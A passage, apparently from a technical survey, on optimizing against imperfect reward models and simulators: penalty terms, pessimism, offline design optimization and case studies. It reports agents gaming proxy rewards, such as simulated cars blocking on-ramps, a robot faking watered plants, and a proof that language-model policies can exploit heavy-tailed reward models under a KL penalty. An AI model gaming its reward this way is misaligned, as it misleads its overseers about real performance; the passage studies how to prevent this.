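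Their theorem follows in a few lines. Standardize both rewards by subtracting the base policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation. The standardized score is then r times the standardized true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder, which has mean zero and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. When the policy changes, the average of the remainder can rise by at most √χ². Measured in standard deviations, therefore,

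true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

With a χ² of 1 and a score gain of 0.8, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.4, while a correlation of 0.5 does not guarantee any gain.

Maximizing the right-hand side is equivalent to maximizing the score minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the score. The penalty is therefore weaker when the score is more reliable. The theorem guarantees an improvement over the base policy only when the right-hand side is above zero.

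### Penalties on actions and on visited states

Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a penalty of this general kind, usually on the KL divergence between the new model's actions and the original model's. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for instead penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the states the two models visit.

A small change in actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. There is a proof that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

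They compared the penalties in five environments. In a traffic simulator, the score was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely. In a pandemic simulator, the score left out the political damage from restrictions, and in a glucose simulator, it gave more weight to the cost of insulin than to health. The fourth environment was a language-model task with a large reward model as the true objective and a smaller one as the score. The fifth was a grid in which a robot could stand in a sprinkler and make every tomato plant look watered.

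The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with figures for traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Chi-squared penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
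| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. Penalizing actions did not improve on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose environments, while penalizing visited states and actions improved on it in all four environments where the two penalties differ. In the pandemic environment, even the best penalty achieved only a small part of the possible gain. For a chatbot, each response counts as one action and ends the run, so the two penalties are the same.

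The chi-squared penalty usually did as well as the KL penalty or better, and it worked over a wider range of strengths. The language model reached 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because each comes from the strength that gave the best result, and a team that cannot measure the true reward would not know which strength that was.

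Penalizing differences in visited states is harder in practice because no formula gives the density ratio. The team trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the ratio.

### Concentrability

Reinforcement learning theory has long used the density ratio over visited states. Theorists call its largest value a *concentrability coefficient*. The idea goes back to Rémi Munos's error bounds for approximate dynamic programming, a family of methods that plan with estimated values. Definitions differ in whether they take the ratio for one policy or the largest ratio over all policies.

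With such a coefficient C, the simulation lemma no longer needs the largest one-step errors. The gap between a policy's simulated and true value is a sum of one-step errors over the states and actions that the policy visits in reality. If it visits none of them more than C times as often as the data contain them, then

gap ≤ C × [δR/(1−g) + g·δP/(2(1−g)²)]

where δR and δP are the reward and transition errors averaged over the data, and g is the discount. A team can estimate both averages from held-out data. The difficulty moves into C, which can be enormous. Suppose a run consists of 50 choices between left and right, each sequence leads to a different place, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always follows one particular sequence reaches the last state every time, while the random data reach it once in 2⁵⁰ runs. C is then about 10¹⁵. The horizon factors in the lemma remain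 as well, so even a C of 1 doesn't make long simulations safe.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the optimizer's choices. If the optimizer makes an option a million times more likely, the logarithm is only 13.8, so the KL penalty is lenient towards rare, extreme choices. Whether this matters depends on the tails of the error. For sub-Gaussian errors with mean zero, the KL divergence limits the damage:

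expected disappointment ≤ σ√(2 × KL)

This bound has the same form as the mutual-information bound. No equivalent bound exists for heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original policy's scores are heavy-tailed, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

One can construct such a policy by choosing a very high score t and raising the probability of exceeding t to a/t. The average score then rises by about a or more. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (a/t) × ln((a/t)/T), where T is the original probability of exceeding t. If T falls as 1/t³ and a is 10, the divergence is about 0.15 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. The policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. This method fails if the scores follow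 a bell curve, because raising the average by 10 standard deviations then requires a KL divergence of at least 50 by any method.

If true values are light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero from the original has almost the same average true value, so if its score is much higher, nearly all of the increase is error. If the error is also light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the best policy under a KL penalty grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

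A chi-squared penalty stops this particular construction, because the penalty is about (a/t)²/T, which is 100,000 at t = 1,000 and grows with t. But if the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, for example if T falls as 1/t^1.5, this penalty shrinks towards zero too. A cap on the density ratio still works, because the bound Kδ requires only a finite average error.

Kwa and colleagues point out that such a policy is one of many that score highly under the penalty, and that training is more likely to let both the score and the KL divergence grow, which may also raise the true value. They are more worried about the common practice of adjusting the penalty to keep the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the score is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its usual answers, and it can stay at the target by letting the quality of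 those answers fall.

The highest-scoring text that the team's search found for Starling 7B-alpha scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, so there is little to exploit in this way. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but would raise its average score by only about 0.02. The team adds that a bounded or light-tailed reward function prevents the problem.

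### Stopping early

A team can also limit the search by stopping it early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when to stop. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return rises as its point moves in that direction. The difference between the score and the true reward is the angle between their directions.

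If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving in the direction of the score at first raises the true reward too. But the possible policies fill a region with flat faces. When the search reaches a face, it has to turn and continue along it, which may lower the true reward. In experiments on grids, trees and randomly generated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

Suppose the engineer knows that the angle is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the score direction is certain to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The score gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so she should stop when this gain falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. With θ = 30 degrees, the threshold is half the steepest rate. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during the search, no other stopping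 point on the path has a better worst case.

The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues contains the same condition. The correlation r is the cosine of an angle, so √(1 − r²) is its sine. Their guarantee is positive only if the score gain exceeds √(1 − r²) times the distance √χ² from the base policy. In both results, the search may continue only while the score gain is large enough relative to the distance moved, and the required ratio is lower when the score is more reliable.

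The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. The rule stops the search as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might fall, although most of them would still be rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

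### Choosing the limit

All these methods need a number for the model's reliability, whether the average error, the correlation or the angle. The post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes taking this number from a generalization bound, a guaranteed limit on a learned model's error on new cases from the same distribution, and using the bound to set the fraction q of a quantilizer.

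The engineer can do this with model B. As before, a test of 200 random designs will most likely show an average error of zero, which would suggest no limit on the search, so she needs an upper limit on the average error instead. After 200 tests without an error, she can be 95% confident that the model scores fewer than 1.5% of the designs wrongly. No error can exceed 100 points, so with the same confidence the average error is at most 1.5 points, and the average true value of the top fraction q of designs is at least their average score minus 1.5/q.

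She knows the scores, so she can compute this guarantee for every q. It is highest at about the top 18% of the list, where the average score is 82 and the guarantee is 74. The true average value of the designs in that pool is about 82. If she had known the true average error of 0.06, the same calculation would have led her to the top 4% and an average of about 87.

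## Changing the model instead of the search

The engineer can also leave the search alone and change the scores it maximizes. She can subtract an allowance for error from each score, or train the model for a kind of accuracy that matters more to an optimizer. If she can still take measurements, she can test the options the search picks and refit the model to the results.

### Subtracting an allowance for error

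*Pessimism* means scoring each option by the model's estimate minus an allowance u(x) for its possible error. Suppose the allowance is valid, meaning that |e(x)| is at most u(x) at every option. It can be small for some options and huge for others. Let c now be the option with the highest value of f̂(x) − u(x), and let b be the best option, as before. Then

f(c) ≥ f̂(c) − u(c) ≥ f̂(b) − u(b) ≥ f(b) − 2u(b)

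The first inequality holds because the model overrates c by at most u(c), the second because c has the highest pessimistic score, and the third because the model underrates b by at most u(b). Hence

regret ≤ 2u(b)

The bound depends only on the allowance at the best option. At the other options, the model can be wrong by any amount, as long as the allowance covers the error. Pessimism helps only when the allowance differs between options. If the allowance is the same ε for every option, the bound is 2ε again and the engineer's choice doesn't change.

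The same inequalities hold with any option x in place of b, so the chosen option is worth at least f(x) − 2u(x) for every x. Even if the engineer knows nothing about the best option, she does about as well as the best of the options that the model is known to score accurately.

For model B, the bound of 2ε is 120 points, so it guarantees nothing. Suppose its ten flawed designs are all among the 1,000 designs with long frames, and the engineer knows the model is exact for short frames. She sets the allowance to 60 for long frames and 0 for short ones. Then no long-frame design has a pessimistic score above 40, so the best short-frame design wins. Her regret is zero if the best design on the list has a short frame. If the best design has a long frame and the best short-frame design is worth 88, she loses 2 points. She also knows before building the winner that it is worth at least its pessimistic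 score.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound of this kind for policies learned from recorded data. With a valid allowance, the bound on regret no longer includes the largest overrating of any policy. They argue that this matters in practice because there are far more bad policies than good ones and the data contain little information about most of them, so a badly overrated policy is probably a bad one.

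They also consider subtracting only a fraction α of the allowance, which gives

regret ≤ (1 + α)u(b) + (1 − α) × (largest allowance at any option)

With an allowance of 2 at the best option and 60 at the worst-understood one, the bound is 62 with no penalty, 33 with a penalty of half the allowance and 4 with a penalty of the full allowance. The full penalty always gives the lowest bound. Buckman and colleagues nevertheless write that the best fraction is generally between none and all of the allowance, presumably because a worst-case allowance is usually much larger than the actual error.

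### Where an allowance comes from

An engineer who knows L can use the earlier limit for smooth errors as a valid allowance. This limit is the absolute error at the nearest tested design plus L times the distance to that design.

A *Gaussian process* replaces this limit with probabilities. It treats the true values of all options as random quantities that follow a joint bell curve, with a strong correlation between similar options. If each value has a standard deviation of s before any measurement, and the engineer measures one design exactly, the standard deviation at another design falls to s√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two values. With s = 20, it falls to 6.2 points for a similar design (r = 0.95) and 17.3 for a less similar one (r = 0.5). *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (Fadhel, Tran and colleagues, 2026)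 gives the general formula for any number of noisy measurements. The measured values don't appear in that formula, so a result far from the prediction doesn't raise the allowance anywhere unless the engineer also re-estimates s and the correlations.

An allowance of two standard deviations is also too small for an optimizer. Even if the Gaussian process is right, it overrates about 2.3% of designs by more than that, or about 230 of 10,000. To cover all 10,000 at once with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 4.4 standard deviations.

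Neural networks have no such formula, so people often train several on the same data from different random starting points and use their disagreement as the allowance. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, build search paths from past designs that follow the gradient of ten networks less closely where the networks' spread is large, rather than subtracting the spread from the scores. The spread shows where the data leave the networks free to differ, but it is not guaranteed to cover their error. If none of the data involve gears lifting out of mesh, all ten networks may overrate the same designs by the same amount.

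The crudest allowance is the distance from the data. Many learning methods penalize a policy for acting differently from the policy that produced the data. Buckman and colleagues show that this is a special case of pessimism with a very loose allowance. The penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate, so even unlimited data may not lead to the best policy, and with a strong enough penalty the method only imitates the data. If the data contain a few runs by an expert and many by a random policy, an imitator copies the mixture, while a method whose allowance reflects how much is known about each action learns to act much like the expert.

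What if the allowance is wrong? Let v be the largest amount by which the model's overrating exceeds the allowance at any option. The first inequality in the proof then loses v, and the bound becomes

regret ≤ 2u(b) + v

Like ε, v is a maximum over every option. The error of the pessimistic score is e(x) − u(x), so the optimizer now favours options whose allowance is too small. If one of model B's ten flawed designs had a short frame, it would keep its score of 100 and win, and the regret would be 50. Pessimism still needs a guarantee at every option, but for the allowance instead of the model. This is easier to satisfy because the allowance can be generous wherever little is known, though this means missing good designs there.

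### Optimizing from a fixed data set

In some fields the engineer can't measure anything during the search. Making and testing a protein is expensive, and testing an aircraft design can be dangerous. She may have to propose new designs using only records of past ones. In this setting, called *offline optimization*, she can't find out by measurement that the search has exploited a model error until the search is over.

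Qian and colleagues review proofs by Balkanski, Singer and others that this can be impossible even for simple objectives, such as convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and easy to minimize for anyone who can evaluate them. One class of convex functions takes values between 0 and 1, and a learner can predict them with a small average error from a moderate number of samples. But unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables, no method can guarantee a value less than about 1/2 above the minimum. The location of the minimum depends on how the variables divide into groups, and the samples almost never reveal the part of that division needed to find it.

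Practical methods therefore try to keep the search from being misled, without a guarantee that it finds the best design. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build the pessimism into the training of a neural network:

1. Take a design from the data and change it in 50 small steps, each in the direction in which the network's score rises fastest. This gives a design of the kind that an optimizer would find.
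2. Compute a loss, which is half the mean squared error on the data plus α times the amount by which the found designs' average score exceeds the average score of the designs in the data.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, and go back to the first step, since a changed network leads the search to different designs.
4. After training, start from the best design in the data, take 50 steps in the same way and return the design where they end.

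The final search takes as many steps as the searches during training, so it should stay in the region where training has pushed the scores down. A large α makes the network so conservative that the search never leaves the data, and a small α has little effect, so the program adjusts α during training to keep the excess in the second step below a fixed limit.

A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose the network could give every design a score independently of the others. The loss is then smallest when

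f̂(x) = (measured value) − α(w(x) − 1)

where w(x) is the density ratio between the designs that the search finds and those in the data. A design that the search finds 11 times as often as the data contain it loses 10α points, and one that the search never finds gains α. The allowance thus depends on how strongly the search favours a design, whether or not the model is wrong about it. A real network can't set its scores independently, so the formula is only a guide.

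Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average score of the designs the search finds is at most their average true value. The proof assumes that the true objective and the network both change at a limited rate, and it uses a simplified theory of how neural networks learn. The guarantee is again an average, now over the designs the search reaches instead of the original data, so a single design can still score far above its true value.

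The experiments compared conservative models with other methods on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a collection of offline problems that includes robot bodies, DNA sequences and superconducting materials. Each method proposed 128 designs and was scored by the true value of the best one. In three of the tasks, the "true" values came from another fitted model. Conservative models were best, or within one standard deviation of the best, on four tasks. Their average normalized score was 0.985. The runner-up, which maximized the mean prediction of several networks, reached 0.852. Maximizing the lowest prediction among the networks, a simple form of pessimism, reached 0.829.

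Ordinary gradient ascent on one network did well on some tasks but badly on others. For the design of a four-legged robot, the best of its 128 proposals scored 0.293, while the data already contained a design that scored 0.565. As the search took more steps, the true value stayed high with a conservative model, but with an ordinary network it rose and then fell, so the result depended on stopping at the right time.

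The best of 128 proposals is a lenient measure for someone who can build only one design. On three of the tasks, the conservative model's median proposal was worse than the best design in the data.

Newer methods have since overtaken conservative models. Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, and conservative models had an average rank of 10.3, only slightly better than ordinary gradient ascent at 12.0. When Fadhel and colleagues gave ten methods only the lowest-valued 1% of the data, conservative models did slightly worse than gradient ascent, with an average rank of 6.1 compared with 5.2.

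### Ranking designs near the top

Most of these models learn by minimizing mean squared error, which penalizes errors that don't affect the choice, such as a constant offset. Several recent papers look for an error measure more closely related to regret.

One option is to judge the model by how well it ranks near-optimal designs above the rest. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts a design as near-optimal if its true value is within some tolerance of the best. It defines *ranking error* as the probability that the model fails to score a random near-optimal design above a random design from the rest.

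A small squared error implies a small ranking error if there is a gap γ in true value between the two sets. The model can rank a pair wrongly only if its error on at least one of the two designs is γ/2 or more. By Markov's inequality, applied to the squared errors,

ranking error ≤ (4/γ²) × (mean squared error on the near-optimal set + mean squared error on the rest)

With a gap of 10 points and a typical error of 2 points in both sets, the ranking error is at most 0.32. With a gap of 1 point, the bound is 32, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. If true values vary continuously, designs just inside and just outside the tolerance are almost equally good, so there is no gap and the bound does not apply.

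Lyu and colleagues also bound the ranking error of a model trained directly on pairs of designs. The bound is the sum of the ranking error on the training pairs, terms for the model's flexibility and the sample size, and a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. If the loss changes at a limited rate, the mismatch is at most proportional to the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. They conclude that ranking beats squared error when the gap is small and the mismatch moderate. But they compare two upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound for one method doesn't prove that its actual error is smaller. The bound for squared error also has no mismatch term, so it seems to apply only when the data represent the near-optimal designs well.

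A small ranking error doesn't guarantee a small regret either, because ranking error is an average over pairs. About 110 of model B's designs have values within a point of the best, and the model ranks them correctly against all the others except the ten flawed ones. Its ranking error is about 0.1%, yet the optimizer picks a flawed design. Ma and Zhao showed that a guarantee requires the model never to rank the worse of two clearly different options first.

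Lyu and colleagues derive a method from this theory that treats the top 20% of the data as near-optimal and trains a network mostly on pairs with one design from that group and one from the rest. They first tested it on a standard function with three equally good peaks, using only the worst 60% of sampled points as data. A network trained on squared error missed one peak almost completely, while the ranking network recovered all three. All the networks' ranking errors rose with distance from the data. On five Design-Bench tasks, the method had the best average rank of the seven methods compared, 1.6 against 2.6 for an earlier ranking method. But the differences in score were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. On one DNA task, for example, the two methods scored 0.686 and 0.675, with standard deviations of about 0.05.

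### Matching the slope

The other candidate is the gap between the model's gradient and the true one, where the gradient gives the direction and steepness of the fastest rise. Suppose that the slope of the error is never steeper than ζ, that no two designs are further apart than D, and that every design on the straight line between two designs is also available. The error then changes by at most ζD between the best and the chosen design. Regret is at most the difference between those two errors, so

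regret ≤ ζD

A constant offset in the model's score doesn't change its gradient, so it doesn't add to the gap between the model's gradient and the true one. Fadhel and colleagues cite a proof by Hoang and co-authors that a gradient search's performance depends on this gap, and describe their training method, Match-Opt. For each pair of designs in the data, Match-Opt compares the measured change in value with the change obtained by adding up the model's gradient along the line between them. That sum equals the difference between the model's scores for the two designs, so the method in effect minimizes the mean squared difference between the model's errors on them. This quantity is also an average over the data, whereas the ζ in the bound is a maximum.

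Match-Opt needs plenty of data. When it was given only the lowest-valued 1% of the data, its average rank among ten methods was 6.9, worse than ordinary gradient ascent. Fadhel and colleagues improved on this by fitting Gaussian processes to the few measurements and using them to generate many artificial objectives that resemble the real one near the data. A network first learns the slopes that these objectives have in common and then adjusts to the real measurements. This method's average rank was 1.3. It assumes the true objective is smooth, at least where its values are high.

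Does the gradient have to be accurate everywhere? Qian and colleagues prove that, for some problems, accuracy along the search path is enough. For a convex function minimized by gradient descent, they assume that the model's gradient is within ζ of the true one at each of the T points that the search visits. If the true slope is never steeper than G, the result is worse than the true minimum by at most

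(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

With G = 10, D = 1 and ζ = 0.5, this is about 0.6 after 10,000 steps, and further search cannot bring it below 0.5. Convexity is essential because it means the slopes at the visited points limit how much better any other point can be.

They prove a similar result for choosing a set of items one at a time, always adding the item that raises the score most. Each item must add less when the set already contains more, as when sensors cover overlapping areas. Choosing 10 of 1,000 items this way requires scoring 9,955 sets, while there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. With exact values, the chosen set is worth at least 65% as much as the best one. This guarantee falls to 59% if the model is within 1% of the true value on every set the search scores, and to 30% if the model is within 10%. A third theorem covers a search that both adds and removes items. Its guarantee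 weakens faster, falling with 100 items from about 33% for exact values to 14% for errors of 1%.

Nobody can verify these conditions from past data alone, because the model determines which points the search visits. Qian and colleagues say that the theorems only motivate their practical method, which links designs from the data into plausible paths of improvement, trains a generative model on the best half of the paths, and uses it to extend them. Its average rank was 3.1 out of 25, better than a ranking method's 4.8.

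### Measuring the winner and refitting

If measurements are possible, the engineer can check the model at the designs the search selects. She optimizes, builds and measures the chosen design, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats. If the refitted model reproduces the new result, the only error left at that design is measurement noise.

Suppose that each refit of model B corrects only the design she has just measured. The first ten designs she builds each score 100 but measure 40. The eleventh is the best design on the list, which scores and measures 90. She needs 11 builds to reach it. Testing 200 designs at random would most likely have found none of the ten overrated designs. The average error falls by only 0.006 points with each of the ten corrections, and the uniform error stays at 60 until the tenth.

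Refitting can also stop while the uniform error is still large. Suppose the list also contains a design worth 95 that model B scores at 20. The search never picks it, so no measurement corrects its score. After 11 builds, the winner's measured value matches its prediction, but the uniform error is 75 and the regret is 5. Measuring winners corrects overrating that would change the choice, but it leaves smaller overrating in place and doesn't reveal underrating.

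To find underrated designs, the engineer can add the allowance instead of subtracting it. If c maximizes f̂(x) + u(x), then

f(b) ≤ f̂(b) + u(b) ≤ f̂(c) + u(c) ≤ f(c) + 2u(c)

so the regret is at most 2u(c). This is *optimism*, and its bound contains the allowance at the chosen option, where pessimism has the allowance at the best one. Either the chosen design is nearly the best, or its allowance was large and measuring it removes a lot of uncertainty. An optimistic choice suits the rounds in which she is still learning, and a pessimistic one suits the final choice, when no further measurement can correct a mistake.

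Real refits also change the scores of designs she hasn't measured. If one wrong friction constant causes all ten flaws, refitting to a single measurement may correct them all. A refit can also create new errors, because fitting a flexible model to the new point may change its predictions elsewhere.

The number of rounds can be large. Suppose each refitted model is exact at every measured design and its error changes by at most L per unit of distance. A new winner can then be wrong by more than h only if it lies more than h/L from every design measured before. With L = 1 and h = 0.1, a unit cube has room for about ten designs that far apart with one parameter and at least ten billion with ten. Most searches concentrate on a small part of the cube and need far fewer rounds, but the worst case is no better than testing on a grid.

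*Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization* (2025) describes a variant that measures the true value at each step and takes only the gradient from a model. Training aligns the model's gradient with the true one, and the paper reports that the variant outperforms traditional methods when measurements are few.

### Staying where the model has been checked

Engineers can also limit each step to a *trust region*, a small region around the current design in which they rely on the model. Suppose the model's value and gradient are exact at the current design, and the slope of the error changes by at most M per unit of distance. Within a distance r, the error is at most Mr²/2, while the predicted gain grows roughly in proportion to r, so a small enough step is certain to improve the design.

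For example, suppose the score rises by 10 points per centimetre of leg length and M is 20. A step of 1 cm has a predicted gain of 10 points, but the error could be as large as 10, so the real gain might be zero. A step of half a centimetre has a predicted gain of 5 points and an error of at most 2.5, so the real gain is at least 2.5.

Since the engineer rarely knows M, she sets the radius by trial. After each step she compares the measured gain with the predicted one. If they roughly agree, she accepts the step and enlarges the region. If the measured gain is much smaller, she shrinks the region, and if there is no gain she also returns to the previous design. Measuring the gradient takes about one extra build per parameter each time she moves, so a design with ten parameters needs about 11 builds per round.

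The method needs the model to be accurate only in the current region and doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. The search ends at a design that no small change improves. A better machine with a different frame may be on the list, but its score could be wrong by any amount.

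## What happened when optimized designs and policies were tested

Most of the guarantees so far depend on a quantity that engineers can rarely measure, such as the model's largest error or the steepest slope of that error. Testing an optimized design or policy does not require knowing that quantity. Researchers have often built the design or run the policy that a search found, and the results range from close agreement with the prediction to complete failure.

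### Creatures that gained energy from nothing

*Evolutionary search* scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, changes them at random and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and co-authors, collects 32 anecdotes about the method, including some of its strange failures. In one, from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks. Some that he bred for swimming moved through the water at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very fast.

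Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which moves a body forward in small time steps and treats its speed and the forces on it as constant within each step. If a weight on a spring oscillates at ω radians per second and each step lasts h seconds, every step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωh)², although a real weight would gain none. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by 1% per second when ω is 1 and by 170% per second when ω is 10. The error was negligible for ordinary motion but large for fast motion, and nothing stopped the search from choosing fast motion.

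In a later soft-robot simulator used by Cheney and colleagues, the size of the error depended on the size of the creature, because the simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The search produced creatures with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed these cells back out, which added energy that let the creatures vibrate across the ground.

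These creatures existed only in simulation, so their simulated speed can't be compared with a measured one. The gap between simulated and real performance is easier to judge in a case from 1997, when Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier deck. The search found nearly perfect programs almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and came out as zero. Because zero force puts no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, the programs received a perfect score, although the real landing would have been about as bad as possible.

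A collection like this cannot show how often searches fail, because people remember and write down the surprising cases. The problem also occurs outside evolutionary search. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) gather 26 more accounts from across machine learning, 16 of them new, and argue that today's large general-purpose models can make such failures worse.

### An agent trained inside a learned game

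In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a simulator instead of writing one. Their agent plays a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the game counts as solved at an average score of 750. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a neural network to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. They then evolved a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside this simulator.

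Early controllers exploited errors in the network's simulation of the game, moving in ways that kept the virtual monsters from firing or made fireballs fade as they formed. The network had learned from random play, so it was unreliable in the unfamiliar states that a trained controller visits. The controller could also find these errors easily because it received the network's internal state as an input. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

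The network predicts a range of possible next moments, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly the program picks among them. At a low temperature, the virtual monsters never fire, whatever the agent does. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the actual game.

| Temperature | Average score in the virtual game | Average score in the actual game | Disappointment |
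|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost the maximum in the virtual game but did no better in the actual game than a player acting at random, who averages 210. At 1.15, the virtual game was harder than the actual one, so the model underestimated how well the controller would do, much as a pessimistic score does by design. That controller also beat the 820 average of the best entry on a public leaderboard. At 1.30, the virtual game was too hard for the controller to learn much.

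The virtual scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so choosing a temperature by them would have given the worst controller of the five. Ha and Schmidhuber had to run the controllers in the actual game to find the best temperature. Such testing is easier with a video game than with a robot.

### Proteins that a predictor was sure about

AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, along with a measure of confidence in the prediction. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used a program that started from a random sequence and changed it step by step, favouring changes that raised this confidence and made several copies of the protein fit together in a symmetric ring.

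The team then made 150 of the resulting proteins in bacteria, all with confidence scores above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Almost none yielded a useful amount of soluble protein. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the intended number of copies and the intended internal structure.

Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found sequences that AlphaFold2 rated highly but that made no physical sense. They kept the predicted shapes and generated new sequences with ProteinMPNN, a network trained on known protein structures to propose sequences for a given shape. Bacteria produced 71 of the 96 redesigned proteins in large amounts. The median yield rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of culture, and 50 proteins had the size expected of the intended assembly. The team also solved crystal structures for seven designs, which typically differed from the prediction by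 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) describe the same test in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, but count 73 soluble proteins instead of 71.

So the predicted shapes were mostly sound, and the error was in the sequences. AlphaFold2 was confident about both groups of proteins. The original search ran it hundreds of times per design and could move to any sequence, whereas the redesign used it only to filter 24 to 48 ProteinMPNN sequences per shape. That filter has a density ratio of at most 48 relative to ProteinMPNN's proposals for a shape.

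Less searching may not explain the whole improvement. ProteinMPNN was trained on proteins stable enough to have their structures determined, so its sequences may be more soluble for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold2's errors.

Other protein studies report similar failures. In *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site*, the original sequence and two from the first round of redesign produced no readily detectable protein, but six of eight sequences from later rounds produced detectable protein. In *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution*, one family of designs failed in the laboratory despite high AlphaFold2 confidence. The search had found those designs unusually fast, often within five generations. The team first took this as a good sign, but later suspected that the search had converged on proteins that could not exist.

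### Simulations that hide what they get wrong

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (1997), Nick Jakobi describes how to evolve robot controllers in a simulator that he assumes will be wrong. The designer first picks a small *base set* of facts about the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, for example that a certain sensor returns a value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. The simulator must also fill in details that nobody measured, such as which value between 0 and 13 the sensor returns. Jakobi varies those details at random from trial to trial and scores each controller on its average over several trials.

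A controller that depends on a made-up detail then does well in some trials and badly in others, so it loses to one that depends only on the base set. Suppose one of model B's flaws appeared in only one of 20 randomized versions, and the other 19 were accurate. The overrated design's average score would drop from 100 to 43, and it would no longer beat a design correctly scored at 90. Jakobi also varies the facts in the base set by enough to cover the difference between the simulator and the real robot, so that controllers evolve to tolerate it. If he varies them too much, no good controller evolves.

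Jakobi reports two sets of experiments. In one, a small wheeled robot did a simple memory task, and in the other, a robot hanging from a gantry told a triangle from a square and steered towards the triangle. Controllers that did well reliably in the simulation were also very robust on the real robots. He counts a transfer as successful if the real robot performs the task, and he admits that this can be a somewhat subjective measure. The measure doesn't require the real score to match the simulated one, so his experiments provide little evidence about disappointment.

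Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tried to find out where the simulator was wrong. Their *transferability* approach fits a function that predicts, from a description of a controller's behaviour, how well the simulator matches reality for that controller. The search can then favour controllers with good predicted agreement. This works like a pessimistic allowance learned from tests, and it fails in the same way if the fitted function is wrong.

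### Simulation optimization bias

*Domain randomization* means randomly varying a simulator's physical constants, such as masses and friction coefficients, during training. Muratore and colleagues ask how far to trust a policy trained on only a limited number of these random simulators. They assume the true objective is a policy's average score over all the simulators the randomization could produce. A policy's score on n of them is an unbiased estimate of this average.

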